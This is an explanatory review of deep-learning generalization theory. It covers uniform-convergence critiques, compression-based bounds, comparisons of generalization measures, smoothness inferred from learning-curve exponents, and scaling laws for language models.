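Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5), where n is the number of training points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions would not affect typical new inputs.

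### Replies and the current debate

The argument depends on the bound being two-sided. The classifier does much worse on the reversed dataset than on new data, but a guarantee only has to rule out its doing much better on the training set than on new data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that no such impossibility result can hold for one-sided bounds. If every classifier in the class has test error at most ε, its test error cannot exceed its training error by more than ε. This does not give a usable method, since choosing the class would require knowing the test errors. The same paper also describes other problems, including one in high-dimensional linear regression, where learning succeeds but even one-sided uniform convergence fails.

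*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained model. The paper splits the gap between test and training error into three parts: the difference in test error between the model and the stand-in, the stand-in's own gap, and the difference in training error between the two. In linear regression with more features than examples, the model is the smallest-norm solution that fits the noisy outputs exactly, and the stand-in fits the same outputs with the noise removed. Uniform convergence controls the stand-in's gap, but the other two parts need a separate argument. This approach seems reasonable, though it means uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

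Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older bounds already account for random-label fitting. Before seeing the data, assign each possible network g a probability P(g), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. For an error between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every g satisfies

R(g) ≤ Rn(g) + √( (ln(1/P(g)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The proof allows the bound to fail for each network g with probability at most δ·P(g), and these probabilities add up to at most δ. A network that can be stored in C bits can be assigned a P(g) of about 2^(−C). The bound then grows with the length of the network's shortest known description, however many other networks the architecture could represent.

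CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Storing the small Inception network at 32 bits per weight takes 53 million bits, which gives a useless allowance of about 19. Describing 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, which gives an allowance just above 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for a network that has memorised them. But guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a description of no more than about 1,400 bits.

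Informative guarantees therefore need strong compression, large datasets or both. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier work guaranteed an error rate of at most 40.9% for MobileViT, an ImageNet classifier. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) obtained guarantees for language models with about a billion parameters. They train a student model on text it generates itself, and a teacher trained on real text picks the samples. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the random seed and the list of picks can rebuild the student. The list is short because recording a pick takes bits only to the extent that teacher and student disagree. For models trained on 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, it comes to about one bit per parameter, or 0.05 bits per token. At this ratio, the bounds get tighter as the models grow.

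Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers the student, not the teacher. As with Negrea and colleagues' stand-in and the compressed image classifiers, the strong guarantee is for a simplified version of the network that someone wanted to use. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows why simplifying helps, since deleting the noisy half of the weights leaves a good classifier with a short description.

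Researchers still disagree about how much this settles. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes uniform-convergence bounds as vacuous at practical scale. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) incorrectly states that Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for any fixed class in deep learning. Their proofs cover only particular constructed examples and two-sided bounds, and they allow that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Ebtekar and colleagues list evidence on both sides and consider it unclear whether explanations of this kind apply to practical networks. They add that a small class can prevent overfitting but cannot guarantee a good fit, and that a preference for simple solutions in a large class has the opposite weakness. Both approaches therefore require some assumption about the problem.

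If trained networks have short descriptions, some property of the task other than smoothness on the raw pixels must be responsible. With 784 pixels and smoothness s = 2, specifying an arbitrary function in the smoothness class to an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 10^392 bits.

### Comparing measures across many networks

A bound can be numerically useless and still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width, batch size and weight decay, with three options for each, which gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained every network to about the same small training loss, so a measure's success could not come just from separating networks that had fit the data from those that had not. The studies of the layer smoothness index α lacked this control.

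They scored more than 40 measures with Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A perfect measure scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average. The right-hand column averages τ over comparisons in which only one training choice varies.

| Measure | Overall τ | Average, one choice varied |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
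| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus a little noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The averages in the second column help readers avoid overrating a measure that detects only one property of a network. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that detected only depth would score 0.362 overall but 0.11 on average.

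Two of the measures, the product of spectral norms and the path norm, are closely related to smoothness. The spectral norm of a layer is the most it can stretch a vector, so the product over all layers limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. The bound built on this product did worst, ranking more than three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. This is little evidence about smoothness itself, because the product can greatly overstate how much a network stretches its inputs. The path norm, which adds up products of weights along every route through the network, did fairly well. It is related to the variation norm that weight decay controls in shallow networks. Sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights is enough to spoil the fit, did best. In shallow networks with one input, flat solutions (those with low sharpness) are also smooth.

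Later tests were stricter. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) used 24 measures to rank over 1.6 million pairs of experiments, and evaluated each measure across a range of settings, emphasising the bad cases over the average. By this standard, no measure did better than chance. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) also found that many measures failed completely for at least one pair of groups. Path and flatness measures were the most robust, as expected from Jiang and colleagues' results, but some spectral measures also did well.

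The *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) on predicting generalisation was meant to make such tests easier. Without a large set of example networks to learn from, entrants had to propose a measure that would be larger for networks with a larger gap between training and test performance.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, identify a more basic problem. Small changes to training that hardly affect a network's performance can change a measure's value or even its trend. For example, adjusting the learning rate can change whether the path norm rises or falls as the training set grows. One of the more reliable measures, from the family of bounds that Wilson favours, does not reflect that some datasets are harder than others. A related bound does track how learning curves differ between datasets, but it is not computed from the trained network.

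Jiang and colleagues' main results do not include the layer smoothness index α, and neither Elisha and Dekel nor Ben-Shaul and Dekel tested it on a comparable scale. The case for α rests on two kinds of evidence that Jiang and colleagues warn against. Some experiments vary the share of random labels, which changes the dataset artificially, and others vary only one or two training choices. Computing α for Jiang and colleagues' 2,187 networks would be a much better test.

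### The smoothness that learning curves imply

Smoothness theorems also predict how fast the error falls with more data. Suppose that the squared error of a network falls like n^(−b). Setting b equal to the exponent 2s/(2s + d) of the basic minimax rate and solving for s gives

s = bd / (2(1 − b)).

This formula allows for noisy outputs. Image labels are nearly always correct, so the rate for exact samples may be more appropriate. For p ≥ 2, that rate is n^(−2s/d), which gives s = bd/2.

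Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured the exponent b for kernel regression and a kernel classifier. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and one group of five classes from the other on CIFAR-10. The exponent was about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and it hardly depended on the kernel or on whether they used regression or classification. For comparison, Nagarajan and Kolter's exponent for a deep network is 0.43. It describes the share of misclassified images, which is proportional to the squared error of the predicted label when there are two classes labelled +1 and −1.

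| Data and method | b | Inputs | s, noisy formula | s, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, kernels | 0.4 | 784 | 261 | 157 |
| MNIST, deep network | 0.43 | 784 | 296 | 169 |
| CIFAR-10, kernels | 0.1 | 3,072 | 171 | 154 |

A label function with more than 150 derivatives is implausible. The function cannot be that smooth if the label jumps from −1 to +1 inside the region that the data fill, because a function with such a jump has smoothness of at most 1/2 when p = 2. It could be that smooth only if a gap with no images separates the classes, so that the function can pass smoothly from one value to the other.

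Spigler and colleagues also quote exponents for leading deep networks from earlier work by Hestness and co-authors: 0.3 to 0.5 for classifying ImageNet, about 0.3 for speech recognition, and 0.06 to 0.09 for language modelling. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, even an exponent of 0.3 would imply a smoothness above 22,000.

### What a fast learning curve can show

These absurd values do not refute the minimax theorem. Its upper bound permits faster rates. Under its lower bound, for each n, every method does badly on some function in the class, but this function can change with n, as do the bumps in the proof, which get narrower as n grows. A real task has one fixed target function, so once there are enough examples to resolve its main features, the error can fall much faster than the worst case over the class. To contradict the lower bound, a method would have to beat the rate on all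 the functions in the class at once.

The curves show that membership of the class does not explain the result. For s = 2 and the 784 pixels of MNIST, the guaranteed exponent is about 0.005, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 examples lowers the guaranteed error by 2%. With an exponent of 0.4, the same increase lowers the error by 81%. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from some property of the digits that the assumption s = 2 leaves out.

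The theorem's rate is also asymptotic, and with 784 input dimensions no real dataset is large enough to come near that limit. A power law may fit well over the available range of n without being the limiting rate.

### Replacing the number of pixels

Spigler and colleagues argue for using the effective dimension of the data rather than the number of pixels. A kernel method predicts by interpolating between nearby examples, so its error depends on how quickly the distance to the nearest example shrinks as the dataset grows. For n examples that fill a d-dimensional region, this distance shrinks like n^(−1/d). They measured it on images and found an effective dimension of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10.

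With these values, the exact formula gives s = 3 for MNIST and 1.75 for CIFAR-10. Both results are believable but imprecise. Nakada and Imaizumi's conflicting estimates of intrinsic dimension would put s anywhere from 2.6 to 7.4 for MNIST and from 0.45 to 1.4 for CIFAR-10.

A more serious difficulty is that the exponent fixes only the ratio s/d. Whatever value of d is measured, some value of s will fit any power-law learning curve, so finding a plausible s is weak support for the theory. A real test needs a second measurement that does not come from the learning curve.

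Spigler and colleagues ran a test of this kind. The eigenfunctions of a kernel are basic patterns, ordered by how readily the kernel method learns them. Their theory suggests that n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n patterns, so the remaining error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the later ones. They estimated these coefficients from the images and labels, and predicted exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1. The calculation doesn't require a dimension or a value of s.

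The underlying proof covers random functions of known smoothness s, sampled on a regular grid without noise. The squared error falls like n^(−2s/d), unless the kernel is too rough to benefit from the smoothness. Simulations with random points on a sphere approached the same exponents as n grew. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) extended this style of analysis, which describes typical functions instead of the worst one, by deriving an exact formula for the error of models built on fixed features. The formula matched the learning curves of several realistic datasets, including some where the features came from a trained neural network.

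This is the best agreement between theory and measured curves here, but it concerns kernel methods and fixed features. It does not test the distinctive claim of Suzuki's theorem, that deep networks adapt to uneven smoothness in a way that linear methods cannot. It also leaves out how a network learns its features.

### Scaling laws for language models

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to scaling laws, the power laws that describe how loss falls as models get larger. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) predicts a loss of at most order N^(−2/d), where N is the number of parameters and d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The squared error of Suzuki's bump construction falls at this rate when s = 1. Dividing 2 by a measured exponent then gives d. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and co-authors reported for language models in 2020 gives a dimension of 26.3. The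 later Chinchilla results by Hoffmann and co-authors, who scaled data and model size together, give about 5.7.

The paper attributes the larger figure to insufficient training data and regards the smaller one as easier to interpret. That may well be right about the training, but it means the inferred dimension of text changed more than fourfold when training methods changed, which a property of the data should not do. The inferred dimension also depends on the assumed smoothness. With s = 2 the exponent would be 4/d, and both dimensions would double. As with images, the exponent determines only the ratio s/d, and the paper infers d from published curves without measuring it separately. The lower inferred dimension of mathematics compared with general language is suggestive, but it restates that the loss on mathematics falls faster.

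Measuring the dimension separately may not settle the matter either. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studies networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The exact solution has a symmetry but does not consist of samples from a smooth surface, so its intrinsic dimension is undefined. Standard estimators still return a plausible number once the solution is slightly perturbed. The fitted power law is similarly misleading. Its exponent is stable enough to report for a clock of one size, but it varies by a factor of 1.5 between sizes, and the theory does not explain why. Text is also made of discrete symbols, so a plausible dimension for a language model's features does not establish that they lie on a surface of that dimension.
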